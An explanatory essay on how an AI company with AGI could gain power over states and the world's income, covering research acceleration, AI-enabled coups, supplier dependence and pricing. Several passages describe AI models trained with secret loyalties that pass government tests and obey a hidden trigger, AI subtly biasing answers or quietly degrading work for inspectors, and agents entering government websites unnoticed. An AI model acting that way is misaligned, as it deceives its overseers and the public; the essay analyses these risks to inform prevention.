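To triple the left side of the equation without more compute, a company needs nine times the labour. Cotra gives a range of four to nine times, then raises it to about ten because faster research uses up the easy discoveries sooner. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times. Cotra finds the result alarming because AI that already multiplies researchers' work by ten will probably multiply it by more next year. If the acceleration compounds, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

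On these assumptions, ten times the labour has only doubled Anthropic's pace. A rival with a quarter of the labour could match the leader's progress in methods if it had four times the compute for experiments. So if compute remains the bottleneck, the company that owns the most chips may have the long-term advantage, even if another company automates its research first.

People can be a bottleneck as well. If AI does 80% of the work ten times faster and people do the other 20% at their old speed, the project takes 28% of the original time (8% + 20%), which makes it about 3.6 times faster. Even infinitely fast AI would make it only five times faster. Anthropic expects human review to hold up development if people can't read code as quickly as Claude writes it. This limit lasts only as long as the company requires human review, and a company in a close race will be tempted to let the AI check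 its own work.

These limits may be a long way off. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic redacted much of the analysis behind that finding, so outsiders can't judge how strong it is. Anthropic says chips, electricity and the limits of current training methods could stall progress, but thinks this is unlikely.

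Leaks and departing staff have helped AI companies keep up with one another, but they help less as progress speeds up. Suppose a rival needs a month to put a stolen idea to use. During that month, the leader's AI improves by about 6% if its capability doubles every year, but by 100% if it doubles every month. Automated research would also leave fewer people who knew the secrets and could take them to another employer. But a rival with strong AI of its own could also copy faster. Copying starts with clues that the inventor didn't have, so there is no obvious reason why AI should speed up invention more than imitation.

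Training on a rival's outputs has limits too. If the leader sells only its second-best model, others may nearly match that model but learn little about the better one it keeps for internal use. The gap between companies' public models could then stay small while the gap between their internal models grew.

A rival's best protection is to automate its own research, and OpenAI is doing so. *Research acceleration* (2026) announces that OpenAI has reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. By mid-August its research agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day worked by a person, although planning tasks, such as deciding what to do, reportedly still made up only a small part of their output. A day of an agent's time isn't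 worth a day of a researcher's, so this figure isn't directly comparable with Anthropic's 26%. But both companies are accelerating, and with their best public models tied, there is no clear sign that either is pulling ahead.

A rival that automates its research three months after the leader can hope to stay three months behind. The table assumes that both companies accelerate equally, so the rival in the example would still be eight times less capable for part of the time. The rival catches up only if progress slows down and the leader hasn't stopped the rival in the meantime.

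## How could control of AGI become power over a state?

A company could be far ahead of every competitor and still have to obey the law. Its offices and data centres are in some country, whose government can tax or sue the company, send in the police or take it over. The company's leaders could gain power over that government only if something weakened the government's ability or willingness to stop them.

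People who want to seize a state need soldiers, officials and ordinary workers to cooperate, and any of them can refuse. *extreme power concentration a map and research directions*, a post on the forum LessWrong, draws on research that treats a coup as a coordination problem. An officer who joins a failed coup risks prison or death, and a coup will fail if most officers stay out, so each officer's decision depends on what the others seem likely to do. In an established democracy, nearly everyone expects nearly everyone else to refuse, which is usually enough to stop a plot before it starts.

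A plot is also more likely to leak when more people know about it. Suppose each person who knows has a 5% chance of reporting it, independently of the others. A plot that needs fifty people would stay secret about 8% of the time, and one that needs five about 77%. If AI could do the work of the other forty-five, the plot would be much less likely to be exposed.

In *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!*, Gunitsky (2026) explains that a dictator's most capable subordinates are also the best placed to overthrow him, so dictators tend to hire for loyalty and govern badly as a result. Gunitsky and the security expert Bruce Schneier argue that AI could let a ruler watch subordinates more closely or replace them. A chief executive who wanted control of a state could use AI in the same two ways, and would already own it.

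### Seizing power with loyal AI

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) examines how a small group, or even one person, could use AI to take over a country. It considers AI that surpasses the best human experts at tasks such as developing weapons, planning strategy and breaking into computers. It identifies three risk factors: AI that is loyal only to an institution's leaders, AI with secret loyalties, and exclusive access to the most dangerous abilities.

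The danger of AI that is openly loyal to one leader comes mainly from governments. A president could insist that military robots and AI officials put the president's orders above the law, and later use them to cancel an election. A chief executive can't demand such loyalty from an army, but may be able to replace the company's employees with AI that obeys only the chief executive. Few people would then be left to notice what the AI was working on.

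A secret loyalty is a hidden disposition, trained into an AI, to serve a particular person or group. Davidson and colleagues think that the leaders of AI projects are the people most likely to create one. Suppose a chief executive orders the AI that does the company's research to make the next model secretly loyal. That model helps to design its successor and passes the loyalty on. The company sells the models to the government, which tests them and finds nothing wrong, because they behave well until the chief executive tells them not to. If the company is far ahead of its competitors, ministries and the armed forces may all be using copies of the same few models, so a single compromised model could hold thousands of jobs at once.

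The chief executive might be able to take power over the state without announcing a coup. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar suggests that the AI could ignore certain orders and follow others, so nobody would have to seize the radio stations.

The plan could fail at several points. An employee might notice the strange training run, or a government test might detect the loyalty. If the army bought its AI from three companies, a loyalty hidden in one company's models would not affect the models from the other two. These defences get weaker as the company's lead grows, because outsiders would be looking for the loyalty with AI less capable than the company's, and the other suppliers' models would be further behind.

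A plotter might not need most of the army. Hadshar notes in the 80,000 Hours profile of the problem that a few battalions have sometimes been enough to take power, because they persuaded the other forces not to intervene. A company might find this harder than a general would. Soldiers who stand aside usually do so because they think the new rulers have already won and will be obeyed, and few soldiers would think that of a software company.

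Exclusive access to AGI could give a company power over a state, even one that had never bought anything from it. With a very large advantage in hacking, the company could disable a country's military AI or turn it against the government. With a large enough advantage in every area, it might persuade officials to give up power, or secretly build a force of its own. 80,000 Hours concedes that building a secret force sounds like science fiction. It would also be harder to hide than a training run, because weapons are made in factories, which need land, metal, electricity and months of deliveries.

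A successful coup would be unusually hard to undo. Strikes and civil disobedience work because rulers need people's labour, but the new rulers could rely on AI instead. They could even replace their own supporters with it. AI could also go on enforcing a dictator's wishes after the dictator's death. However, Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) argue in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* that AI has inherent weaknesses as an instrument of repression.

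### Depending on one supplier

A company could gain a great deal of power over a government just by being hard to replace. Cotra expects police forces and armies to rely on the leading company if its lead becomes large enough, and compares the worst case to a government run by foreign double agents. That case requires AI that is loyal to the company, but the company would have a strong bargaining position even if its AI did exactly what the government asked.

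Suppose a country's tax office, hospitals and air defences all run on one company's AI, and switching to another supplier would take a year. The government wants to break the company up. The company doesn't have to threaten anyone, because ministers can work out what a year of bad service would do to them. The government can put up with the trouble of switching if a competitor's AI is nearly as good. But if the competitor's AI is far worse, switching could leave the country unable to defend itself against an enemy with better AI, and the government will probably drop its plan.

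80,000 Hours tells a longer story of this kind about a fictional company, Apex AI. Fearing that China will overtake it, the American government puts all AI development under a council of officials and company executives. Apex gets three of the nine seats and supplies the council's security systems, data analysis and AI advisers. Some years later, the president proposes to block a merger that would give Apex control of 60% of the compute that the country's AI runs on. The council's economic models predict collapse if the merger fails, and the proposal quietly disappears. In the story, Apex's AI is subtly working for Apex. But even an honest forecast would have caused much the same problem, because Apex had a stake in the answer and nobody else on the council had AI good enough to check it.

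The company would depend on the state too. It needs electricity, building permits, courts that enforce its contracts and staff who can enter the country. Many governments can also legally force a supplier to keep delivering in an emergency. Such an order would be harder to enforce on this company than on a factory that makes artillery shells. An inspector can count shells, but the company could keep delivering while making its AI slightly worse at tasks that inspectors don't understand.

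### When the state no longer needs its citizens

The company could also gain power legally and slowly, by growing rich while everyone else becomes less important to the government. Governments have selfish reasons to look after their citizens, because healthy and educated people do more work, pay more tax and are less likely to rebel. As 80,000 Hours points out, automation could remove these reasons. If AI does most of the work and AI companies pay most of the tax, a government can neglect its citizens without losing much revenue, but it could lose a lot by annoying the companies.

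Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) call the wider process gradual disempowerment. People influence institutions deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy, and also without trying, because firms, armies and governments need people to function. Kulveit and colleagues argue that a long series of small improvements in AI could weaken both kinds of influence without anyone planning a takeover. Elections might continue throughout. But a government that ignores an election today risks strikes, unpaid taxes and soldiers siding with protesters, and it would have less to fear if none of these could hurt it.

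Oil states offer a partial test of this idea. *Position* (2026), a paper that proposes a tax on AI tokens, compares the future state to Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman, where the government lives mostly on oil money and so has less reason to serve its people. The paper also claims that most citizens of such states live in abject poverty. This is wrong for Saudi Arabia and Oman, which have used oil money to fund extensive public services while their citizens have very little say in how the country is run. They are a better comparison than the paper suggests, because people may put up with having no power if they are comfortable. Hadshar describes to 80,000 Hours an American version in which nobody has a job, candidates compete to offer the best handouts, and a few oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment behind the scenes.

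Norway is a more hopeful example. It was a democracy long before it found oil, and it still is one. What happens to a state that stops needing its citizens' taxes may depend heavily on how strong its institutions were beforehand.

Oil states also show that the power citizens lose doesn't automatically go to the company that pays the taxes. The Saudi state, for example, owns most of Saudi Aramco. A government that got 80% of its revenue from one AI company would be afraid of losing it, but would also be strongly tempted to take it over. The company's best protection would be that it could stop work or leave more easily than an oil company could. Although it couldn't move its data centres, it could move a copy of its model abroad.

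Money can buy political influence more directly, though spending it doesn't always work. Leading the Future, an American political fund set up to discourage AI regulation, started in 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman. Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, found the fund in serious trouble less than three weeks before the November 2026 elections. It had reported no new donations for a quarter, and funds that favour AI safety had become major spenders. But $100 million is less than 0.2% of Anthropic's annual rate of sales in August. The owner of the only AGI could spend a thousand times as much, and it's hard to know whether voters who dislike a cause would also resist spending on that scale.

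*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI while people steadily lose influence. That progress might be interrupted, because AI companies need working power grids and customers with money, and mass unemployment could turn voters against them while votes still mattered. A slow loss of power at least gives people time to respond, if they can see it happening.

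### Who helps the public understand?

People increasingly ask AI to explain the news, so an AI company could influence what they hear about its own growing power. Suppose 200 million people ask the same model whether a merger should go ahead. If its answers change the minds of one in fifty, that is four million people. Each conversation would be ordinary and reasonable, and the bias would show up only if someone compared a very large number of answers. A company's training could also make its AI favour the company without anyone intending it.

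A company could also try to influence the people who make the decisions. 80,000 Hours imagines a lobbying campaign that studies each member of Congress individually and offers them money and superhuman help with re-election. According to *extreme power concentration a map and research directions*, a British government study found AI models more persuasive than expert human canvassers in ordinary chats. Persuading people is easier in a study than in politics, where opponents can reply, and 80,000 Hours acknowledges that people may already be quite good at resisting manipulation. It thinks this kind of interference probably wouldn't concentrate power by itself, but could stop people from resisting the other methods.

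AI could also make the public harder to fool. *AI and democracy* (Page, 2026) describes how citizens could use AI agents to check politicians' statements against the evidence and against their earlier statements. This takes time and expertise today, and AI could make it quick and easy. It would work on company executives as well as politicians, but only if people could choose between AI from different companies. If one company supplied every good model, people who asked its AI about the company's mergers, or whether it had become too powerful, would have no competing model to check the answers against.

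### How likely is a company to succeed?

A small group has never controlled humanity's future, so estimates of the chance that one will are judgements, not measurements. In November, *Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026) put the chance that fewer than 25 people end up with such control at about 23%. The pseudonymous author, whose estimates appeared in Forethought's newsletter, gives wide ranges and says they combine gut feelings with a simple model that is itself based on gut feelings. The 23% assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and that AI reliably does what the people controlling it intend. Someone who thought there was only a 50% chance that both would happen would have to halve the estimate.

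Most of the 23% comes from routes that involve a head of government. The two largest are an autocracy that overtakes the democracies in AI, and a democratic head of government who teams up with a leading AI company. Routes that involve only a company leader add up to about 8%. The author rates these routes lower mostly because the company's own government is well placed to notice the threat and could use its powers against the company.

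The 8% excludes a chief executive who shares power with a president, although that person might end up almost as powerful as one who acted alone. It is also the chance of controlling humanity's future, which is a much more extreme outcome than controlling one country. When Davidson and colleagues announced their report on LessWrong, they suggested that the best way to take over the world might be to start with a coup in the United States, or in whichever country led in AI. Some people who managed the coup would presumably fail to take over the world, so a company's chance of taking over a single state could be higher than 8%.

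*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 272 experts about 24 risks, carried out in late 2025. The survey had three rounds and used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then change their answers. "Power centralization" got an average severity of 3.47 out of 5, and no risk scored above 3.49. The experts gave it an 18% chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030 if companies and governments carried on as they were. When the experts each chose the three risks that worried them most, 23.5% included this one, and only weapons and cyberattacks came up more often.

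The study behind the 18% defines the risk as any AI-driven concentration of power and resources that leads to an unfair distribution of benefits and more inequality. The threshold for a catastrophic financial loss is $100 billion, less than a thousandth of the world's yearly output. The 18% is therefore not the chance of a coup, and an expert could give a high figure without expecting any company to threaten a government. Saeri and colleagues also accept that biases may have pushed the estimates up.

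The study is more informative about how hard the problem would be to fix. With practical and affordable precautions, the experts' estimate for power centralisation fell from 18% to 11%. Their estimate for reckless competition between developers fell further, from about 17% to 7%. One expert called power centralisation "perhaps the most stubbornly persistent risk", because the organisations that develop AI are often the best placed to benefit from it.

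### Would the government step in first?

The low estimate for companies acting alone depends on the government's ability to stop them. No AI company has an army, while a state can send police into a data centre, freeze the company's accounts through the courts, and have its electricity cut off. To overpower a state, a company would have to make all of these powers ineffective without first giving the state a reason to use them.

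A government can act only on what it knows, and for now it relies heavily on AI companies to tell it. The leaders of the largest AI companies signed a set of commitments at the White House in September 2026. *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026) reports that the commitments left audits to the companies' own boards and gave no public authority the job of receiving reports or imposing penalties. Reuters reported in December that six companies had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month, which should help if the auditors get to see the strongest internal models. Görgen also reports that OpenAI's agents got into websites of two US government bodies in mid-2026, and that the company didn't notice at the time. This wasn't an attempt to seize power, but it gives little reason to think officials would quickly notice a company that was trying to hide something.

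The government would also have to act fast enough. A six-month inquiry is quick by official standards, but if the leading company's AI doubled in capability every month, it would be 64 times as capable by the end of the inquiry. The pace METR estimated for Anthropic this autumn would mean a doubling every six months in the earlier example. The AI would then be only twice as capable when the inquiry ended, and the government would have a good chance of keeping up.

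Governments might take over the leading companies before one could overpower the state, as Bostrom expected. In a comment on Cotra's essay, a reader called Linch argues that partial or full nationalisation is much more likely than a company overpowering the state. Linch expects the executive branch to gain a lot of control over which models companies release and what values they train into them. This is a serious objection to the idea of a company ruling alone, because a government that notices how much its army depends on one supplier has an obvious motive to take control of it, and the law usually allows this or can be changed.

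Nationalisation would not necessarily remove the company's leaders from power. In the Apex story, it gives them three seats on the council that runs the country's AI. A model trained beforehand to have a secret loyalty would also keep it after the change of ownership, and would then be inside the government. If the government gained full control, a president could end up with the loyal AI workforce people had feared a chief executive would have. Linch acknowledges this problem, and 80,000 Hours warns that closer government oversight could make a takeover by a company harder but one by officials easier.

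A would-be usurper also has to trust the AI. Someone who suspected it might pursue its own goals would take an enormous risk by firing all the humans and giving it control of the army. Perfectly obedient AI would remove that risk, but the usurper would still have to be sure that it was obedient.

This may matter much less if AI stops improving before it can do most human work. There may be a fairly low limit to how persuasive anything can be, or to how much AI can speed up its own development. Hadshar told 80,000 Hours that if AI stayed at its present level forever, extreme concentration of power wouldn't be much of a concern. Some companies would still have a lot of influence, but no more than companies have had before.

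## How much of the world's income could the owner of AGI take?

A company with AGI could take a large part of the world's income, without breaking a law or defying a government, by selling work that people do now. In the United States, workers get about 60% of national income, which is called the labour share. The other 40% goes to the owners of companies, machines, buildings and land. The labour share has changed surprisingly little since the Industrial Revolution, as the economist Alex Imas told Patel in a June 2026 debate with fellow economist Philip Trammell. Trammell's explanation was that, in a sense, nobody has ever fully automated anything. Even in American computer and electronics manufacturing, about half of the income goes to workers if you count everyone who helped make the parts and machines, but AGI with good enough robots could do every step of that work.

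### How income moves from workers to owners

Suppose a bank pays a lawyer $100 to check a contract, then finds an AI that does it for $90. The lawyer loses $100, the owners of the AI and its chips get $90, and the bank saves $10. If the AI cost $5, the lawyer would lose the same $100, but the bank would have $95 left to spend on other things, some of which need human workers. So workers as a group do worst when AI is only slightly cheaper than they are.

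*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) models the American economy up to 2030 and includes this effect. In its extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, the economy is 32% larger than it would have been without AI, and workers' share of income has fallen from 60% to 45%. Workers as a group then earn about as much as they would have without AI (45% of 132 is 59.4, against 60% of 100), while the owners' income is about 80% higher. Wages in office and professional jobs are 11.5% lower than they would have been, and wages in other jobs are 34% higher. The scenarios aren't forecasts, and the model leaves out advances in robotics. Anthropic's research institute published the paper.

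The split also depends on how quickly investors can build more capital. In the paper's middle scenario, AI does 12% of the work and raises productivity by about 3%. If investors could supply as many chips and power stations as anyone wanted at the usual return, wages would be 5.5% higher than without AI. In the model, capital arrives more slowly, so its owners earn a higher return and wages rise by only 1.9%. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) describes a race between automation, which lowers wages, and new capital, which raises them by making people more productive at the tasks they still do.

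*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) argues that once AGI can do every kind of work, nobody will pay a person more than it would cost to have a computer do the same job. Compute keeps growing while the amount of human labour doesn't, so labour's share of income falls. If workers produce 100 units and AI produces another 100, the labour share is a half. If compute then grows a hundredfold, AI produces 10,000 units and the labour share falls to about 1%, though workers earn the same as before.

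Restrepo also argues that total wages can't fall below their level before AGI, because workers could always set up a zone without AGI and produce what they used to. The argument requires compute and human skill to be the only scarce resources. As Restrepo acknowledges, it fails if workers have to outbid data centres for something else, such as land or electricity. Even if total wages rose, individual workers could lose a great deal.

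### Would the labour share fall to zero?

Until now, workers have benefited when the rich accumulated capital. Trammell and Patel, in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, think robots would eventually end this. If a workshop has more hammers than workers, another hammer earns its owner very little, while a person who can swing one becomes more valuable. If robots can swing the hammers, the owner no longer needs that person.

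As AI becomes more plentiful, the labour share falls only if firms can easily substitute AI for workers. The test is whether firms use over 10% more AI relative to workers when AI becomes 10% cheaper relative to workers. If they do, spending shifts from wages to AI. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) proves that an expansion of AI lowers the labour share exactly when this condition holds, and that wages can rise at the same time. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates indicating that the condition has not held for capital in general so far, at least in the United States, but they expect full automation to change that.

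Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, replies that the owners' share could rise from 30% to 70% and stop there. To reach 100%, either human work must become worthless, or capital must keep growing faster than labour forever. Capital keeps growing only while it pays savers enough to wait for their money, perhaps 3–5% a year after allowing for wear and obsolescence. Rapid progress makes old equipment obsolete sooner. If a chip earns 35% of its price in a year but loses 33% of its value because better chips have come out, its owner makes only 2% and will stop buying chips.

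People may also keep paying for work done by humans. In *What will be scarce?*, Imas predicts a growing "relational sector", where customers value a service partly because a human provides it. In one experiment, people valued a unique art print much more if a person had made it than if an AI had. When there were 500 copies, the human-made print lost much of its value, but the AI-made print kept its value.

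Trammell accepts that this could keep the labour share high, but doubts that it will. In Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), he points out that many other things could stay scarce too, including land, historical artefacts and anything a monopolist sells. Arts, entertainment and recreation now make up only 1.1% of the American economy. Trammell told Patel that a Mongolian economist centuries ago might have expected people to get tired of yurts and yoghurt and spend all their money on singers, but people invented new things to buy instead.

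Even a 70% share for owners would make incomes much more unequal, because few people own much. The Gini coefficient measures inequality from 0, where everyone has the same, to 1, where one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth, and over 0.9 for stock in public companies. If nearly all income came from capital, income would be at least as unequal as wealth. But the owners would include landlords, chip makers and people with pension funds, so an AI company would not necessarily get most of the money.

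### Who holds the scarce input?

In Restrepo's model, the income goes to whoever owns the compute. The inventor of AGI earns nothing from the invention, because everyone can use it. A real company would try to keep the invention to itself, but its earnings would depend on what else was scarce.

If a job is worth $100 to a customer, and the chips and electricity an AGI needs to do it cost $20 to supply, somebody gets the remaining $80.

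| Situation | AI company | Chip and power suppliers | Customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| One company has AGI, chips are plentiful | $80 | $0 | $0 |
| Several companies have AGI, chips are plentiful | $0 | $0 | $80 |
| Several companies have AGI, chips are scarce | $0 | $80 | $0 |
| One company has AGI, one firm makes the chips | $40 | $40 | $0 |

The last row assumes that the two monopolists split the money evenly. If several companies have AGI and chips are plentiful, the companies undercut one another until the price is $20. If chips are scarce, the companies bid against one another until using the chips costs nearly $100. A company that owns its chips, as Google does, would collect this money itself.

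The price of the job may fall below $100. The customer pays that much because a person would charge it. If AGI puts millions of accountants out of work and they offer to do the job for $60, the owner of the AGI can't charge more than $60. So even a monopolist couldn't collect everything the world now pays in wages, because the workers it displaced would compete with it and push down the price of the work.

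Owning a lot of something useful doesn't guarantee a growing share of income. According to research that Patel mentions, the number of transistors in the world has grown at least a trillionfold, yet the share of the economy spent on computing has fallen. Each addition made the next one less valuable. AI may have reversed this for now. Patel says Nvidia's H100 chip cost more to rent in mid-2026 than three years earlier, even though much better chips had come out. So far, demand for chips has outweighed the obsolescence that Albrecht describes, and part of the gain from better AI is going to chip owners.

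Suppliers of energy and raw materials might do less well. Owners of natural resources get only about 5% of world income, and Trammell and Patel think this share could stay low for a long time. The share would presumably rise towards 100% if robots covered the planet with factories and solar panels, because there would be nowhere left to build.

Factory owners also have bargaining power. In a Forethought essay on whether one country could outgrow the rest of the world, Tom Davidson imagines American AI telling German workers how to build robots in German factories. A single AI company could charge a monopoly price and take most of the gain, but competition among several might leave most of it with the German firms. Either way, the robots would be in Germany and could build more robots there.

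### The windfall mirage

In *The AGI Windfall Mirage*, Graylin (2026), a technology investor and adviser, argues that the first company to reach AGI will make far less than its investors expect. Graylin reports that many of them hope to capture roughly all the wages paid to white-collar workers, about $9 trillion a year in the United States and $30 trillion worldwide. The worldwide figure is a quarter or more of everything the world produces in a year.

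Graylin expects most of the gains to go first to the firms that use AI, and then to their customers as competition lowers prices. In a study of 51 business deployments that he co-wrote, firms got very different results from the same technology. The median productivity gain was 71% where AI agents worked alone and passed only difficult cases to people, and 30% where people had to approve the AI's work. Graylin and his co-authors attributed the difference to the organisation rather than the AI model. This is good evidence that AI companies don't capture all the value today, when customers can choose between several of them, but it is little help in estimating what a monopolist could charge for the same gains.

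Graylin also compares AI companies to Cisco, which made internet equipment and became the world's most valuable company in March 2000. Its shares then lost about 86% of their value and didn't return to their peak until December 2025, although the internet grew as much as its supporters had predicted. But Cisco's revenue kept growing too. Its investors lost money because they had paid too much for the shares, and a company can disappoint its investors while still earning an enormous income.

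Graylin's argument is strongest if cheap models stay close behind the best ones. He compares frontier models to supercars in a world that mostly runs on buses and mopeds. So far, customers have kept paying for frontier models. In May 2026, Anthropic's sales were running at $44 billion a year. Graylin attributed this partly to novelty and expected the growth to fade, but by August the rate had passed $65 billion. That is still less than 0.1% of world output, and a good part of it goes to chip and cloud companies. If a company's lead grew so large that no cheap model could do the same work, most of Graylin's argument would no longer apply.

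### Could one company outgrow everyone else?

A company could also increase its share of world income by growing faster than everyone else. Suppose it produces 2% of the world's output and doubles its output every year, while the rest of the world grows by 5% a year. The ratio of its output to everyone else's starts at 2/98 and is multiplied by 2/1.05, or about 1.9, each year. The company would produce half of world output after about six years and 99% after about thirteen.

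The company's share would depend on how long it could keep doubling. Graylin points out that the American monopoly on nuclear weapons lasted only four years. Four years of doubling would take the company from 2% to 21% of world output. If it then grew at the same rate as everyone else, it would stay at 21%, still far more than any company has today.

The company would also run out of customers. If the world's output starts at 100, then after thirteen years the company produces about 16,400 and everyone else about 185. Even if the others spent everything they earned on the company's output, they could buy only about 1% of it. So a company can't reach a 99% share just by selling AI. It would have to use nearly all of its output itself, mostly to build more factories, robots and power stations.

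Davidson considers a company with a monopoly on frontier AI that acquires $1 trillion of the world's roughly $400 trillion of productive physical capital and has nine months before a competitor catches up. To overtake the rest of the world in that time, the company would have to double its capital every month, since nine doublings turn $1 trillion into $512 trillion. Davidson expects capital to double about once a year soon after AGI, so nine doublings would take about nine years. He later added that faster doubling was more plausible than he had thought, because the company's AI might have gone through an intelligence explosion by then.

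### When a larger economy grows faster

Davidson's main argument is about countries, and it doesn't require the leader to have better technology than everyone else. An economy can't quickly produce more workers today, but with AGI and robots it could. More output would pay for more labour, which would produce still more output, so the growth rate would rise as the economy got larger. If an economy of size Y grows at the rate aY, its size after t years is

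Y(t) = Y0/(1 − aY0t),

where Y0 is its size at the start.

If a = 0.001, a bloc of countries with an output of 60 starts out growing at 6% a year, and the rest of the world, with an output of 40, starts out growing at 4%. After 16 years, the bloc's output is 60/0.04 = 1,500 and the rest's is 40/0.36 = 111, so the bloc's share rises from 60% to 93%. Under the formula, the bloc's output becomes infinite eight months later, so the formula can describe growth only until some resource runs out. Davidson notes that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth very much.

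As with AI capability, a fixed head start becomes more valuable as growth speeds up. In an example from Forethought, an economy 50% larger than another is about 14 years ahead at today's growth rate of 3%. If output eventually doubles every two years, the same 14-year lead makes the larger economy 128 (2⁷) times the size of the other.

This argument favours whoever starts out larger, and a company starts out smaller than the rest of the world. If a company starts at 2 and the rest of the world at 98, the company initially grows at 0.2% a year and the rest at 9.8%. After ten years the company has reached 2.04 and the rest 4,900, so the company's share has fallen from 2% to 0.04%. To do better, the company would need technology that the others lacked and a way to keep them from getting it.

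Even the United States would be too small on its own. It produces about a quarter of the world's output, so other countries could trade with one another and outgrow it. A country or bloc would need more than half of world output. Davidson thinks the leader in AI could reach that share, because Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and a similar rise would take the United States to about 70%. The United States would still depend on foreign suppliers such as ASML. If it suddenly stopped trading, Davidson imagines that output might temporarily fall to a third of its previous level everywhere.

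Davidson finds the spread of technology the most convincing objection. Other countries can copy, buy or reverse-engineer what the leader has to invent. American firms would want to profit from selling their inventions abroad, but each sale would teach foreigners something. He concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only through "a concerted and well-coordinated effort" to stop its technology from spreading. This would mean banning profitable sales and accepting slower growth for a while, and he is unsure whether any country would do it.

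A company would find this easier in one respect, because its board could decide not to sell. But it would then give up the sales it needed to pay for $1 trillion of factories, and its government would see the factories being built.

The company would also keep only as much of its income as governments allowed. Trammell and Patel expect capital to become harder to tax, because robot factories could move to almost any country once they no longer needed skilled workers nearby. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dos Capital*, objects that they assume governments will keep respecting private property on any scale. If voters still controlled the state, he would expect them to tax or confiscate the largest fortunes. If voters had lost control, how much the company kept would depend on whoever controlled the state instead.

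## How would a company price access to AGI?

A company with AGI has to decide who may use it and what they will pay. It could set one price for everyone, charge different customers different prices, sell to a single customer, or sell to nobody. Its choice affects both how many people can use AGI and how rich the owners become. A policy that makes the owners poorer may not give anyone else access.

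Suppose it costs $100 a year to serve one customer. Ten firms would each pay up to $10,000 for access, and a hundred people would each pay up to $500. If all of them get access, the total gain is $139,000, made up of $9,900 for each firm and $400 for each person.

A monopolist that has to charge everyone the same will choose either $500 or $10,000. At $500, all 110 customers buy, and the company makes $400 on each, or $44,000. At $10,000, only the ten firms buy, but the company makes $9,900 on each, or $99,000. So it charges $10,000 and shuts out a hundred people who would each have paid five times what they cost to serve. If there were 238 or more such people, it would earn more by charging $500, and the firms would get AGI for a twentieth of what it was worth to them.

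Price discrimination means charging different buyers different prices for the same or nearly the same product. If the monopolist can charge each firm $10,000 and each person $500, it serves everyone and keeps the whole $139,000. If several companies sell equally good AGI instead, competition brings the price down to $100. Everyone still gets access, but the $139,000 goes to the buyers.

| Situation | Price | Who gets access | Sellers' gain | Buyers' gain |
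|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monopolist, one price | $10,000 | 10 firms | $99,000 | $0 |
| Monopolist, a price for each buyer | $10,000 or $500 | everyone | $139,000 | $0 |
| Competing sellers, plenty of compute | $100 | everyone | $0 | $139,000 |
| Competing sellers, compute for ten customers | $500 to $10,000 | 10 firms | $4,000 to $99,000 | $95,000 to $0 |

The number of users would be the same under the discriminating monopolist as under competing sellers, but the monopolist would keep all the gains that competition would give to buyers. If price discrimination were banned in this example, the monopolist would go back to charging everyone $10,000, so the hundred people would lose access and the firms would be no better off.

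These figures measure what buyers would pay, which depends partly on how much money they have. AGI might do more good for a sick person who can afford only $500 than for a firm that would pay $10,000 to save on accountants.

### When there isn't enough compute

A shortage of compute can shut people out even without a monopoly. If there is only enough compute for ten customers, competing sellers can charge anything between $500 and $10,000, and the ten firms buy all of it. If there is only enough for nine, the price rises to nearly $10,000 and the owner of the compute gets most of the gain, as in the earlier example of the $100 job.

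More chips would help the hundred people in this situation, but breaking up a monopolist wouldn't. With room for sixty customers, the price falls to $500 and fifty of the people get access. However, a monopolist may have caused the shortage. A company that plans to charge $10,000 needs only enough compute for ten customers, so it has no reason to build more. A regulator would have difficulty detecting this, because the company's full data centres would look much like those of a company that couldn't get chips.

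Sellers could allocate scarce places by lottery. With ten places and 110 entrants, fewer than one firm would win on average, and the expected gain would fall from $99,000 to about $12,600. If winners could resell their places, firms would still end up with nearly all of them, but they would be paying the winners, so the gains would be more widely shared.

### Tiers and personal prices

A company can charge each customer a different price only if it knows what access is worth to them and can stop them from reselling it. An AI company is unusually well placed to do both, because customers can't simply pass on a copy of the model and the company can often see what they use it for. If a customer asks an AGI to check the documents for a billion-dollar merger, for example, the company can infer that the answer is worth a lot to them.

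If the company can't tell its customers apart, it can offer different versions at different prices and let them choose. Suppose it adds a basic version that does everything the hundred people want. They would still pay $500 for it, and a firm would value it at $3,000. A firm that bought the basic version for $500 would gain $2,500. To keep firms on the full version, the company has to let them gain at least as much from it, so it can charge no more than $7,500. It makes $114,000, compared with $99,000 at a single price, and everyone gets some kind of access.

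The company has an incentive to make the basic version worse than it needs to be. Suppose it slows the basic version down until people value it at $400 and firms at $1,000. It can then charge $400 for the basic version and $9,400 for the full one, and its profit rises to $123,000, even though the slower version costs the same to run. If the basic version were worth more than $4,500 to a firm, the company would earn more by withdrawing it. None of this would work if a competitor sold the full version for $100.

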